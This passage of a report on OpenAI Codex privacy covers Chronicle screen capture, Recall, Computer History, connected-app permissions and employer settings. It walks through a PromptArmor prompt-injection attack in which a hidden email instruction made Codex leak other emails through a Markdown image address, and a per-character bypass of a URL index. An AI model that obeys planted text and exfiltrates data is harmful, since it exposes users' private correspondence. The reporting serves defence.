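The customer's name might not end up in the summary, because Chronicle doesn't send every image and the model may leave the name out. But the developer doesn't approve the images sent or the summary, and can check the summary only after Chronicle has saved it.

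Different retention and training terms apply at each stage:

| Data | How long it lasts | Can OpenAI train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen captures on the Mac | Chronicle deletes those older than six hours "while Chronicle is running" | No |
| Screenshots on OpenAI's servers | OpenAI doesn't keep them after processing, unless the law requires it | No |
| Summaries on the Mac | No time limit; the user can delete them | Not unless Codex uses them in a session |
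| Summary contents that Codex adds to a later session | Presumably as long as the rest of the session | Yes, if the user's ChatGPT settings allow it |

OpenAI promised not to train on screenshots, but it might train on information taken from them. For example, if Chronicle wrote the customer's name into a summary and Codex used that summary the next day, the promise no longer covered the name.

OpenAI also mentions only screenshots in its promise. It presumably treats the text extracted from them and the file paths the same way, but it doesn't say so.

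### When Chronicle wasn't running

Some press reports left out the condition on the six-hour limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now watches your screen to remember what you're working on* reported deletion after six hours, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Chronicle feature lets Codex read your screen, raising privacy concerns* specified that this happened while the feature was active.

If the developer looks at the payment page at 5 p.m. and quits Codex at 5:30, Chronicle won't be running at 11 p.m. to delete the six-hour-old capture. The capture would probably stay on the Mac until Chronicle ran again or macOS cleared the temporary folder.

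The same could happen if the developer turned Chronicle off permanently. OpenAI doesn't say whether turning it off deletes the remaining captures, or whether cleanup continues while Chronicle is paused. Someone who turned it off after opening a sensitive page might therefore have kept the image longer than someone who left it on. It was safer to open the temporary folder afterwards and delete anything left there.

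### Controls and warnings

To turn Chronicle on, a user had to enable Memories, switch on Chronicle below it, accept a consent dialog and grant the macOS permissions. After that, the user had four main controls:

- **Pause Chronicle from the menu bar.** OpenAI advised this before meetings and before viewing sensitive content. It worked only if the user knew what was about to appear and remembered to pause.
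- **Turn Chronicle off in settings.** This stopped new captures, but OpenAI doesn't say that it removed existing summaries.
- **Delete or edit the summary files.** OpenAI recommended this for making Codex forget something, although it advises against relying on manual edits for ordinary memories. It doesn't explain whether the information could survive in other notes that Codex had already written.
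- **Keep memories out of a particular thread.** This used the ordinary per-thread memory settings and didn't stop Chronicle from capturing the screen.

OpenAI warned that captures and summaries could contain sensitive information and that other programs on the Mac could read both. It also told users not to record meetings or communications without the other people's consent. Chronicle had no access to the microphone or system audio, but a video call can still show faces, shared slides and written messages on the screen.

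Chronicle quickly used up a subscription's Codex allowance because it ran agents in the background to write the summaries. Users could choose a smaller model for this, which would presumably have used less of the allowance.

OpenAI also warned that Chronicle increased the risk of prompt injection. Computer Use exposes Codex to text in the apps it operates. Chronicle also exposed Codex to pages the user was reading on their own, perhaps with no Codex task open.

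A planted instruction would have had to appear in a capture that Chronicle selected, be kept in the summary and then influence a later task. No published test shows how often this happened, but the attacks on other agents' memories described in the previous section make it plausible. Pausing Chronicle was a poor defense because users often can't tell beforehand that a page contains hostile text.

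### The comparison with Microsoft Recall

Critics compared Chronicle with Recall, a Windows feature that saves screenshots so users can search for things they have seen. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and delayed it after a backlash. The newsletter The AI Economy, in its article on Chronicle, quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, calling Recall "a dangerous honeypot for hackers".

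Windows Central's *OpenAI's new feature is just like Windows Recall* describes Chronicle as less controversial in theory because its scope was limited to developers' work. Chronicle was meant for that work, but OpenAI doesn't say its captures were limited to it. If a bank statement was open next to the code editor, Chronicle could capture both.

Microsoft has since redesigned Recall. It explained the new security model in Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) and describes the current settings in Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*. Compared with this version, Chronicle had weaker protection in most respects:

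| | Chronicle | Recall after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off | Off |
| Images on the computer | Six hours while Chronicle was running | Until they reach the user's time or storage limit |
| Encryption | None for summaries; OpenAI describes none for captures | Images and the search index, always |
| Processing | OpenAI's servers | The user's own PC |
| Exclusions | OpenAI describes none, only a pause button | Chosen apps and websites, and private browsing |
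| People who appear on the screen | The user should get their consent | Microsoft describes no way for them to opt out |

The two features are about equal on opt-in. Chronicle did nothing until the user had turned on two settings and accepted a warning, so the critics can't base their case on people being recorded on their own computers without knowing it.

Chronicle's summaries were ordinary text files. Disk encryption on a Mac protects such files if someone steals the computer while it is switched off, but not from a malicious program running in the user's account. Microsoft's Recall is much better protected. It decrypts images in an isolated part of the computer's memory that even an administrator can't read, and users must confirm their identity with Windows Hello, normally by face or fingerprint, before they can see anything.

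In 2026, a security researcher's tool called TotalRecall Reloaded renewed doubts about Recall's security, despite its encryption. The AI Economy reports that the researcher claims to have extracted data with the tool, but Microsoft classified the finding as "not a vulnerability". Microsoft says the window in which users view their images runs outside the protected area, so some data has to leave that area whenever somebody uses Recall. Still, an attacker has to get past more barriers than with a folder of text files.

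Chronicle processes screenshots on OpenAI's servers, while Microsoft's Recall saves and analyzes images without a cloud connection. The AI Economy argues that using servers creates another target for attackers and raises questions about subpoenas. OpenAI's promise not to keep screenshots reduces both risks, but it has an exception for legal requirements, and users can't verify deletion. The objection to using servers is the critics' strongest point, because Recall shows that a company can build a searchable record of the screen without sending images off the computer.

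Chronicle kept images for less time than Recall. A thief might find months of images in Recall, but would usually find only a few hours' worth in Chronicle's temporary folder. However, the thief might prefer Chronicle's summaries to a large collection of images, because the summaries were already in readable text.

A Recall user can block a password manager once, whereas a Chronicle user had to pause Chronicle each time they opened one. Recall also has a filter, on by default, that tries to avoid saving passwords, credit card numbers and national ID numbers. These controls are more dependable than a user remembering to pause, but website filters work only in supported browsers, and parts of a blocked site can still appear, for example in the browser's history.

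Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has solved the problem of recording bystanders. Gizmodo's *Windows’ Controversial Recall Is Back* advised readers to be prepared if their friends, family or coworkers planned to use Recall, because one person's choice to record affects everyone who writes to them. OpenAI at least told Chronicle users to get consent, but left it to them to do so. Recall keeps a colleague's message on the user's PC, while Chronicle could send it to a company with which the colleague had no agreement.

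Recall is also mainly a search tool, while Codex can edit files, run commands and operate apps. A false or malicious memory can therefore do more damage in Codex, and encrypting the memory files wouldn't have removed that risk.

Chronicle still drew less alarm than Recall had. The AI Economy attributes this partly to Chronicle's smaller audience. Microsoft had promoted Recall as a main feature of a new class of PCs, while Chronicle was an experimental option in a coding app. But users who turned Chronicle on had at least as much at stake as Recall users.

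### Computer History replaces Chronicle

OpenAI released Computer History on 13 August 2026 as a feature of the ChatGPT desktop app, which Codex had joined in July. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* quotes documentation that calls the feature "a rebuilt system rather than a rename".

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Computer History records interaction events, such as clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, but not screenshots, screen recordings, microphone input or system audio. It also collects text that apps make available through macOS's accessibility features. As with Chronicle, a model turns this record into summaries that ChatGPT and Codex can use.

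| | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Images of the screen | Actions and text |
| Time on the Mac | Six hours while Chronicle was running | Up to 48 hours |
| Where the Mac keeps it | A temporary folder | The ChatGPT app's own protected storage |
| Processing | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's servers |
| Summaries | Unencrypted text files | Unencrypted text files |
| Apps and websites | No exclusions described | The user chooses which to include or exclude |
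| Private browsing | No exclusion described | Excluded |

Computer History doesn't record images, which removes one of the main objections to Chronicle. *Dear diary*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, explains that Computer History can read a video's title and description but can't see the video. If the user looks through photos, it gets the file and folder names. It also doesn't read password fields that show dots instead of characters.

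Users can now block particular apps and websites, or allow only those on a list. They can also delete the last ten minutes, hour or day of history, or all of it. In *Hands-On with Computer History*, MacStories' reviewer began by excluding three apps that store passwords. That is a sensible start, but a list of allowed apps is safer because it excludes newly installed apps until the user adds them.

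Computer History still produces a very detailed record. Kaspersky reports that forensic researchers counted about 3,500 events in two hours of normal use, or roughly one every two seconds. In the MacStories test, ChatGPT wrote a summary every ten minutes. One was almost 700 words long and named the document the reviewer was writing, a screenshot file, an internal upload tool and a colleague the reviewer had messaged. If every summary were that long, the summaries for an eight-hour day would total more than 30,000 words.

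Kaspersky says Computer History can read text as the user types it into a field, so it might capture an angry reply that the user deletes before sending. Chronicle's occasional images were less likely to capture such text. Users might also not expect a record of their actions to include so much of what they write.

The summaries remain the easiest part to steal. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes told Help Net Security that they could give infostealers, malware that copies valuable data, a ready-made map of someone's workday. Kaspersky agrees. Both companies sell security software, but their argument follows from how OpenAI stores the files. macOS confines some apps to their own files, so Kaspersky is wrong to say that any app on the Mac can open the summaries. OpenAI says, more carefully, that programs running under the same user account may be able to read them.

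OpenAI still processes the raw record on its servers. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* reports that the company doesn't keep the events afterwards or train on them. Summaries that ChatGPT or Codex brings into a conversation follow the user's usual chat settings, according to Kaspersky, so the training terms still differ as they did with Chronicle.

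Prompt injection also remains a risk, because a malicious web page can contain its instructions as text. MacStories' test shows how closely memory and action are now connected. When the reviewer asked Codex to send a draft to a colleague, Codex used Computer Use to find the file and put it in the right Messages conversation. If a planted memory changed the file or the recipient, Codex could leak a file in the same way.

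OpenAI also offered Computer History more widely than Chronicle, to Business and Enterprise customers as well as Pro subscribers, although it is off by default and administrators must first allow it. It wasn't available in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland at launch, but OpenAI extended it to those regions on 20 August.

People on the other side of a conversation still have little protection. OpenAI tells users to pause collection during communications unless the people involved have agreed. MacStories' reviewer doubts that many users will do this, even though it takes one click in the menu bar. Kaspersky points out that a summary can also preserve the contents of a disappearing message. The sender wouldn't know, and only the Mac's user could have prevented it, by pausing Computer History or excluding the messaging app.

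## How is data from connected apps protected, and how did it leak?

When a user connects a service such as Gmail or Slack, the service's sign-in limits what Codex can reach, and approval prompts limit what Codex can do there. Neither stopped a leak that PromptArmor reported to OpenAI on 21 April 2026, five days after the update. An email with hidden instructions led Codex to send the contents of other emails to an outsider. No approval prompt appeared because the app sent the data by loading an image in Codex's answer. OpenAI has since stopped the Mac app from loading remote images, but data can still leak in other ways.

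### What installing a plugin grants

Installing a plugin gives Codex new instructions and perhaps new tools, but doesn't by itself give it access to the user's accounts, such as email. According to *Plugins*, OpenAI's product documentation from late May, a plugin's skills work as soon as the user installs it. If the plugin includes a connected app, the user also has to sign in to that service, either during setup or on first use. Installing a plugin doesn't change the user's approval settings.

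OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), a June document for business customers, explains how users sign in to connected apps. The user logs in on the service's own page and agrees to a list of permissions, such as reading files or a calendar. OpenAI never sees the password. It receives a token, a digital key that works only for those permissions, and keeps the token out of the text the model reads, so a planted instruction can't simply make the model reveal it.

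This protects the account better than its contents. Codex can read only what the user has permission to read, but for most people that includes years of email, and an attacker doesn't need the token to get it.

When Codex sends data through a connected app, that app's terms and privacy policy apply. If Codex copies a customer's complaint into a Jira ticket, for example, the company behind Jira holds that text under its own rules, regardless of the user's ChatGPT settings. OpenAI tells organizations to treat anything they send to a custom MCP server as shared with an outside party. It says that connected apps receive only what is in each request, not all of a user's memories, though a request could include something Codex remembered.

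A plugin can also contain code. The whitepaper describes hooks, scripts that run automatically at set points, such as before Codex uses a tool. OpenAI advises organizations to check which commands a plugin's hooks and MCP servers start, which credentials they need, and where they connect. Few people who install a plugin will follow this advice. By November, some plugins carried an "OpenAI Verified" badge. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* says the company reviews these plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness, but that the badge doesn't replace an organization's own security review.

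Uninstalling a plugin removes its bundle from Codex, but its apps stay installed in ChatGPT until the user manages them there. Someone who uninstalls the Gmail plugin over a security concern would also need to disconnect the Gmail account in ChatGPT's settings.

### Permission to read and permission to act

Codex decides whether to ask for approval before using a connected app largely based on how the app's tools are labeled. A tool is a single function, such as "search messages" or "delete file", and its maker can label it as read-only, as having side effects, or as destructive. Codex always asks before using a tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. For tools labeled as having other side effects, OpenAI writes only that Codex "can" ask for approval. Its spring documentation describes no general requirement to ask before reading.

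Asking when labels conflict is cautious, but a label can also be missing. Suppose a company's own MCP server for customer records has a "clean up duplicates" function that permanently deletes some records. If the programmer forgot to label it destructive, this rule wouldn't make Codex ask. The risk is probably highest with custom servers like this one, which OpenAI says it does not vet or certify.

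Users who want Codex to read from apps without asking them to approve changes can have it reject MCP approval requests automatically, while they still answer other kinds of prompts. The task may then fail, but without changing anything.

These safeguards treat acting as dangerous and reading as fairly harmless. That makes sense for accidents, since an agent that can only read a mailbox can't delete or send anything in it. But the April leak needed only permission to read. Reading puts private information into the model's context, along with text written by strangers, who may want that information.

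### Retention and training

OpenAI's terms for this data depend on the type of account, and they are much clearer for organizations than for individuals:

| | Business, Enterprise and Edu | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Training on connected-app data | Not by default | Presumably depends on the user's ChatGPT data settings |
| Retention of connected-app data | Follows the workspace's retention settings | Presumably the same as for the rest of the conversation |
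| Training on Computer Use screenshots | Presumably not by default, like other business data | Depends on the user's ChatGPT data settings |
| Retention of Computer Use screenshots | Presumably follows the workspace's settings | No separate period that OpenAI has made clear |

The first column is based mainly on the whitepaper, which says connected-app data is excluded from training by default for all three kinds of organization. The June Codex documentation states more broadly that Business customers get "No training on your business data by default", which should cover screenshots too.

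For personal accounts, the main control is the "Improve the model for everyone" setting described earlier. An email that Codex reads becomes part of the thread, so the setting very likely applies to it. Unless the setting is off, OpenAI may train on what Codex reads in a connected mailbox. OpenAI promised not to keep Chronicle's screenshots after processing or train on them, but it doesn't seem to have made the same promise for Computer Use.

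According to the whitepaper, an ordinary connected app fetches data when needed and doesn't keep it in long-term storage. That wording can mislead, because the whitepaper also says that OpenAI treats the results like anything else in the conversation, under the workspace's retention settings. So OpenAI doesn't copy the whole mailbox, but the passages Codex retrieved may last as long as the conversation does. "Sync" apps instead build an encrypted, searchable index of an organization's files in advance and update it every hour.

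Codex can also save session transcripts on the user's computer, and OpenAI suggests that users who don't want this review their history settings. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't remove emails that Codex has already quoted in a saved transcript.

These terms bind OpenAI and, separately, the connected service. They offer no protection if somebody else gets Codex to send the data elsewhere.

### How one email exposed the others

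PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, the public advisory of 21 May, describes a test built around an ordinary request. OpenAI's email plugin came with a skill for sorting through an inbox. The test went like this:

1. The user asks Codex to help review their emails.
2. Codex reads the inbox, which includes an email from an outsider with hidden instructions. Codex doesn't display the emails as it goes through them, so the user has no chance to notice.
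3. The instructions lead Codex to put an image in its answer. The image's web address contains the text of other emails.
4. The app tries to load the image. The address belongs to a Google Form that the attacker controls, and the request submits the text to the form.

The attacker could then open the form's responses and read the emails, which included legal correspondence, an organization's financial plans and security notifications. The user took no further action after the first request. PromptArmor wrote in a guide from early May that the attack worked in Codex's default permissions mode.

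The advisory doesn't report how many times PromptArmor tried the attack, how often it worked or which model Codex was using. It shows that such a leak was possible, but not how likely one was for a user who received a hostile email. PromptArmor's commercial interest in alarming findings matters little here, because OpenAI accepted the report and later published its own description of the same mechanism.

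The attack would have worked through any source that strangers can write to, not just email. For example, the developer of the invoicing app has Codex read customers' bug reports in a Slack channel, and a hostile bug report there could have exposed other Slack messages or the app's source code.

### Why no approval prompt appeared

Codex writes its answers in Markdown, a text format that can include images by web address. An app that displays the answer has to request each image from a server, and the request includes the image's address. If the address contains private text, the server receives that text even if no image appears.

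None of Codex's controls treated this as an action:

| Control | What it covers | Why it didn't stop the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in to the email service | Which account Codex can reach | The user had connected the mailbox |
| Approval for connected apps | Tools that change something | Codex only read emails |
| Network limits | Commands that Codex runs, and programs they start | The desktop app fetched the image while displaying the answer |
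| Auto-review | Actions that already need approval | Codex made no request |

If the planted text had told Codex to forward the emails through the user's account, Codex would have had to call a tool with side effects, and the user might have seen a prompt. The image required no such call because the model only had to write an answer.

A prompt would have been useful just before the app contacted an unfamiliar address, but the app had no working check at that point. More prompts of the existing kind wouldn't have helped much. If Codex had asked before reading the inbox, the user would have said yes, since that was the task.

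### A known route

Security researchers had known about this kind of leak for years. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an early 2026 post on Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, recounts how he reported it in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added a first check to ChatGPT in December 2023, but for a time left it out of the macOS and iOS apps. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, January 2026) describes an almost identical case in another company's email assistant, in which the emails also ended up in a Google Form.

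OpenAI had published a good defense on 28 January. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained that private data can leak when an agent loads an image or previews a link in the background. To prevent this, OpenAI kept an index of web addresses that its crawler had found on public pages, without access to anybody's conversations. An agent could automatically load any address in the index. For other addresses, the agent had to try something else or the user would see a warning.

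The company rejected a simpler list of trusted websites, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one. Almost any such list would also have allowed the Google Form, because it is on Google's domain. The January check would probably have stopped PromptArmor's attack if the Codex app had applied it to images, because a web address containing the text of somebody's private emails would not have been in a public index.

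So the app probably didn't apply the safeguard. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* lists the Atlas browser, Deep Research, Canvas and ChatGPT's apps as using the safeguard or something similar, but doesn't list Codex. The Embrace The Red post had warned that some developers at OpenAI might not know about the safeguard and might fail to use it. PromptArmor reported the leak less than three months after that post.

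This reflects worse on OpenAI than the injection, because OpenAI knew how to stop an app from quietly loading a web address containing private data, while nobody has found a way to make a language model ignore every planted instruction.

### The flaw in the official record

On 6 July, OpenAI published an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, on a matching flaw. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), OpenAI describes how the Codex desktop app for macOS loaded remote images from the model's answers. Text planted in a connected tool's result, or in any other untrusted source, could lead the model to put sensitive data in an image's address, and the app would send that data without a click. The data at risk included access keys, source code and information from connected apps. The entry lists only the Mac app as affected.

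The entry credits "wuzzi23" with the original report and Itay Ravia of Cato Networks, a security company, with reporting the flaw independently. "wuzzi23" is very likely Rehberger, who uses the similar name wunderwuzzi23 online.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored the severity at 6.5 out of 10, or medium. NIST's *CVE-2026-14898 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, has no separate score. CISA rated the possible loss of confidentiality as high but marked the attack as needing some action by the user. PromptArmor wrote that no action was necessary beyond the first request. Both are referring to the same step, in which somebody asks Codex to read the hostile text. If that request didn't count as user action, the standard formula would give 7.5, or high. For someone who has Codex check their email every morning, the higher score is arguably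 fairer.

OpenAI knew of no exploitation in the wild, and CISA's assessment was the same. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have had little reason to notice the leak and the entry doesn't explain what OpenAI checked.

This may be the flaw that PromptArmor found, since the mechanism is the same and the dates are close. However, PromptArmor isn't among the credits, its advisory gives no CVE number, and neither document refers to the other. Most likely, several people found the same weakness and OpenAI credited only some of them, but the published evidence doesn't confirm this.

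According to PromptArmor's advisory of 21 May, OpenAI had already fixed the problem, but the CVE entry lists every version of the Mac app before 26.527.31326 as vulnerable. The first two parts of that number look like a date, 27 May 2026, which would be six days after the advisory.

There are at least two ways to reconcile them. OpenAI may have blocked PromptArmor's attack by 21 May, perhaps through a change on its servers, and then fixed the wider weakness in the next week's app. Or PromptArmor may have added the statement after first publishing the page. Its timeline dates the report, the validation (14 May) and the public disclosure, but not the fix. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because a company that reports a flaw responsibly usually waits for a fix before publishing.

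The version number is the safer guide for users, because someone who read the advisory on 21 May and kept using the same version of the app may still have been exposed to a variation on the attack. OpenAI advises anyone who can't update to avoid untrusted content and connected-app data, which would rule out most of the plugins' intended uses.

### What the fix closed and left open

The fixed app no longer loads remote images from Markdown. This is blunter than the index of public addresses, but better for this purpose because the index can be bypassed. The Embrace The Red post describes how an attacker can set up a separate public page for each letter and digit, wait for OpenAI's crawler to find them, and then have the agent spell out a secret by visiting them in order. This method is slow but could leak a short password. It doesn't work through images if the app loads no remote images. The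 drawback is that users don't see ordinary web images in Codex's answers, though most users don't need them.

The fix did not address the first half of the attack, in which the model follows instructions in a stranger's email. The programmer Simon Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta". An agent is at risk of leaking data when it can access private information, reads text from people who may be hostile, and has some way to send information out. Willison explains in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that leaks through Markdown images are only one common form. He also points to a hole Ayush Paul found in a web tool that Anthropic had designed to prevent such leaks.

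An email plugin supplies the first two ingredients at once, because the private messages and the hostile one sit in the same inbox. Removing either would make the plugin useless for this job. That leaves the way out, and OpenAI closed one. Codex may still have several others, depending on what the user has set up:

- a connected app that can send messages or edit shared documents;
- a command with network access;
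- a signed-in browser, where planted text on the screen raises the same problem.

Plugins make this harder to track because they work together. An attacker can use a Slack message to request data from Google Drive and then try to send it out through a third app. A user who looks at each plugin separately may find nothing worrying. PromptArmor's guide treats every plugin as both a possible source of planted text and a possible route for data to leave.

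Willison (2026) wrote in June that AI labs' training seemed to have made attacks with planted instructions much harder, after about 6,000 attempts failed in a test. He still advised against any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through. Data leaks do this kind of damage, since nobody can make an email private again after an attacker has read it.

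Users can reduce the risk by not giving Codex all three ingredients in one task. The developer of the invoicing app could turn off the Gmail plugin before having Codex read customers' bug reports. In the late-May version, this meant changing one line in Codex's configuration file and restarting the app. For tasks that involve the inbox, the developer could leave command network access off and avoid approving a browser. Doing this by hand is tedious, and most people probably won't keep it up. Keeping notes from such threads out of memory takes a separate step.

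### App permissions since the summer

OpenAI later gave users more explicit choices about connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page from about September, lists four levels:

| Setting | Reading | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Doesn't ask | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Doesn't ask if the risk is low | Doesn't ask if the risk is low; may ask about or refuse the rest |
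| Allow all actions | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask about supported actions |

Not every app or account offers every permission level. The general setting for an account doesn't include "Allow all actions", though that level may be available for a single app or connection. A user with two Gmail accounts can choose a stricter level for one. Each prompt shows the app and the proposed action, and the user can allow the action once or refuse it. "Always allow" is available only for some personal accounts, and not for actions that need extra safety review. Employers can restrict apps further.

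The third level is the hardest to judge because OpenAI doesn't define low risk precisely. It gives examples of actions that may need more review, such as sending a message, editing or deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing sensitive information. But ChatGPT considers several factors for each action, so users can't predict exactly when it will ask.

Confirmation is better understood as a default that people can relax than as a strict requirement. The June whitepaper stated that ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before changing anything in an outside service, but a few pages later it said administrators could choose broader use. According to the help page, some users can now turn the prompts off.

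The whitepaper also warned that ChatGPT's apps and Codex have related but separate controls. Limits on custom MCP servers in ChatGPT don't directly govern Codex in the terminal or a code editor. This is easy to overlook because ChatGPT and Codex share a desktop app. A developer who has added an MCP server directly to Codex should also check Codex's own settings.

None of the four levels would clearly have stopped the April leak, since even "Always ask" only asks for confirmation before a step the user had requested. The levels are useful against mistakes and planted instructions to send or delete something.

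Permission to read matters more now that some plugins support events, which start a task when something happens, such as a reply in a conversation or a change to a document. Before, an attacker had to wait for the user to ask Codex about their email. With an event that responds to new replies, the attacker's own message can start the task, even while the user is asleep. Such tasks are safest when they can read only one narrow source, cannot send anything out, and leave a draft for the user to review.

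## What can an employer enforce?

An employer can make many of these decisions for its users. On ChatGPT's business plans, administrators can turn off Computer Use, block Full Access and choose who reviews approval requests, and staff can't undo those choices. By November 2026, administrators could also limit Computer Use to named apps. They still can't control what Codex does inside an app they have allowed, and their logs probably contain less information about a click than about a command.

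### Requirements and defaults

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* documentation from June 2026 describes two kinds of setting. Requirements, which administrators write in `requirements.toml`, are limits that staff can't override. If an employee chooses a forbidden value, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies them. Managed defaults, in `managed_config.toml`, are starting values that staff can change during a session. Codex restores the defaults at the next launch.

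For example, an administrator might set `web_search = "cached"` as a managed default. Codex then starts each session with OpenAI's stored index of web pages, but an employee can switch to live pages. If the administrator puts `allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]` in the requirements instead, nobody can use live search, even in Full Access.

To stay compatible with older setups, Codex treats the `approval_policy` and `sandbox_mode` entries in `managed_config.toml` as requirements. An administrator who means only to suggest a sandbox mode there may therefore impose it.

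Codex can get requirements from OpenAI's servers when an employee signs in with a Business or Enterprise account, from the company's device-management software on a Mac, or from a file on the computer. If these conflict, OpenAI's servers take priority, then the device-management software, then the file. Lower-priority sources can still fill in anything the others leave unset.

### The main switches

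| What the employer controls | Name in `requirements.toml` |
|---|---|
| Computer Use | `computer_use`, under `[features]` |
| Locked use | `remote_computer_use` |
| Codex's control of websites | `browser_use`, under `[features]` |
| Memories | `memories`, under `[features]` |
| Connected apps | `apps`, under `[features]` |
| MCP servers | `mcp_servers`, a list of approved servers |
| Sandbox modes | `allowed_sandbox_modes` |
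| Approval policies | `allowed_approval_policies` |
| Who reviews approval requests | `allowed_approvals_reviewers` |
| Files Codex may not read | `deny_read`, under `[permissions.filesystem]` |

The name for locked use comes from the 21 May entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. The names for Memories and connected apps come from the general feature list in OpenAI's configuration reference, which administrators can use in requirements.

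Secondary guides don't always match OpenAI's documentation. PromptArmor uses `allowed_approval_reviewers` with the value `auto_reviewer`, while OpenAI uses `allowed_approvals_reviewers` and `auto_review`. PromptArmor's example for the in-app browser also sets `browser_use` instead of `in_app_browser`. OpenAI doesn't explain what Codex does with a misspelled requirement, but if Codex ignores it, the limit the company meant to set won't apply.

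An employer can make Auto-review compulsory by listing only `auto_review` as a reviewer, or let staff choose by also listing `user`. PromptArmor recommends allowing only human reviewers in all but its most permissive profile, because it sees Auto-review as letting the agent choose to leave its sandbox. This overlooks the fact that a separate agent does the reviewing. Banning Auto-review makes most sense for a team that sees few prompts, since tired users often approve requests without reading them.

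Administrators have coarser control over memory. They can turn it off, but OpenAI's June page lists no requirement that keeps memory on while excluding threads with outside text. PromptArmor suggests setting `disable_on_external_context` as a managed default, but staff can change managed defaults.

Administrators can use the `deny_read` setting to narrow Codex's wide default access to files. For example, they can block `~/.ssh`, where SSH keys are usually stored. Codex then disallows Full Access so that it can enforce the block. On Windows, the block doesn't cover files that shell commands read.

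Administrators can also forbid particular commands or require approval for them. When rules conflict, the strictest one applies, so a company could require approval for all commands that begin with "python", even if an employee has written a rule to allow them.

Plugins have further controls in ChatGPT's Admin Console, which PromptArmor says also apply to Codex. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new plugins and apps are generally off by default for Enterprise and Edu customers, while apps are on by default for Business customers. For many apps, administrators can:

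- allow reading but not changes;
- decide whether functions that the app's maker adds later start switched on;
- restrict which email domains staff can connect, which keeps out personal mailboxes.

Some Enterprise customers can also block the agent from accessing Outlook emails with chosen sensitivity labels. This would limit what a leak like the one in April could expose, provided staff label their emails. A plugin that contains only skills is harder to restrict. Once an administrator enables it for the workspace, other eligible members can use it even if their role shows it as disabled.

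### A company with one exception

Suppose the company behind the invoicing app wants its programmers to use Codex for code but not for controlling their desktops. The testing team is the exception, because it needs Codex to operate the invoicing app and a phone simulator. The company-wide requirements could include:

```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]

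[features]
computer_use = false
browser_use = false
```

The first two lines rule out Full Access and the "never" approval policy. The last line is needed because turning off only Computer Use would still let Codex work in an employee's signed-in Chrome through Browser Use.

In June, the company could have used a separate policy to turn on Computer Use for the testing team, but OpenAI's documentation described only an on/off switch. Each tester would have decided which apps to approve. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* for that month mention controls for individual apps, but only on Windows.

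OpenAI's November guide for administrators describes app rules for both Mac and Windows. On a Mac, a rule uses the app's bundle identifier, a fixed name such as `com.example.invoices`. The testing team's policy could be:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Computer Use | On |
| Default app access | Block |
| Invoicing app and phone simulator | Allow |
| Saving "Always allow" approvals | Off |
| Enabling locked use | Off |

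If several rules match the same app, Block takes precedence. Testers presumably still have to approve the two allowed apps, and with saved approvals off, they can't choose "Always allow". The company should ban locked use before testers get Computer Use, because the ban doesn't stop locked use on a Mac where someone has already enabled it.

The company also has to check how its policies combine. In June, Codex applied only the first group policy that matched a person, so a testing-team policy containing only `computer_use = true` could have left testers without the company's sandbox limits. In November, several policies could apply to the same person, but a policy marked "Stops after match" made Codex skip those below it, including the company baseline. Administrators can preview the result for one tester before saving.

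The company can use these settings to set its basic rule, but not more detailed rules about what Codex does inside an app. For example, OpenAI describes no setting that would let Codex open an invoice by clicking but prevent it from deleting the invoice.

Administrators can block chosen websites, or uploads to them, but OpenAI lists these as controls on Browser Use. If the company also allows Chrome as a desktop app, Codex may be able to reach the blocked websites through Computer Use. The testing team's list should therefore leave browsers out, and its copy of the invoicing app should contain only invented customers.

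### How OpenAI configures Codex for its staff

OpenAI described its internal set-up on 8 May 2026. It requires staff to use the sandbox and limits web search to the stored index. Codex's commands can connect to expected addresses, such as OpenAI's own domains, without approval. They need approval for unfamiliar domains and can't connect to pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. Staff must sign in through OpenAI's ChatGPT workspace, and Codex keeps their credentials in the operating system's secure store.

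Auto-review was on, but the sample turns it on in `config.toml`, the ordinary settings file, not in the requirements. If the sample matches the real set-up, staff could probably switch back to manual approval until OpenAI made Auto-review mandatory, which it had done by October.

The commands that OpenAI's sample rules allow outside the sandbox without approval include `kubectl get`, which inspects Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run their servers. The command only reads, but it can print stored passwords and keys if the engineer's account has access to them. An employer copying the sample should narrow that rule.

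Codex keeps logs of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network blocks. When OpenAI's security software flags unusual behavior on a computer, an AI agent uses these logs to work out what the employee asked for and what Codex did. OpenAI's security team then reviews the analysis. OpenAI's account of this process doesn't mention Computer Use, so it is more useful to an employer that wants to control the commands Codex runs than to one concerned about what it clicks.

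### PromptArmor's criticisms

PromptArmor sells security services, but OpenAI's documentation provides a check on the three main criticisms in its May guide of what employers can enforce.

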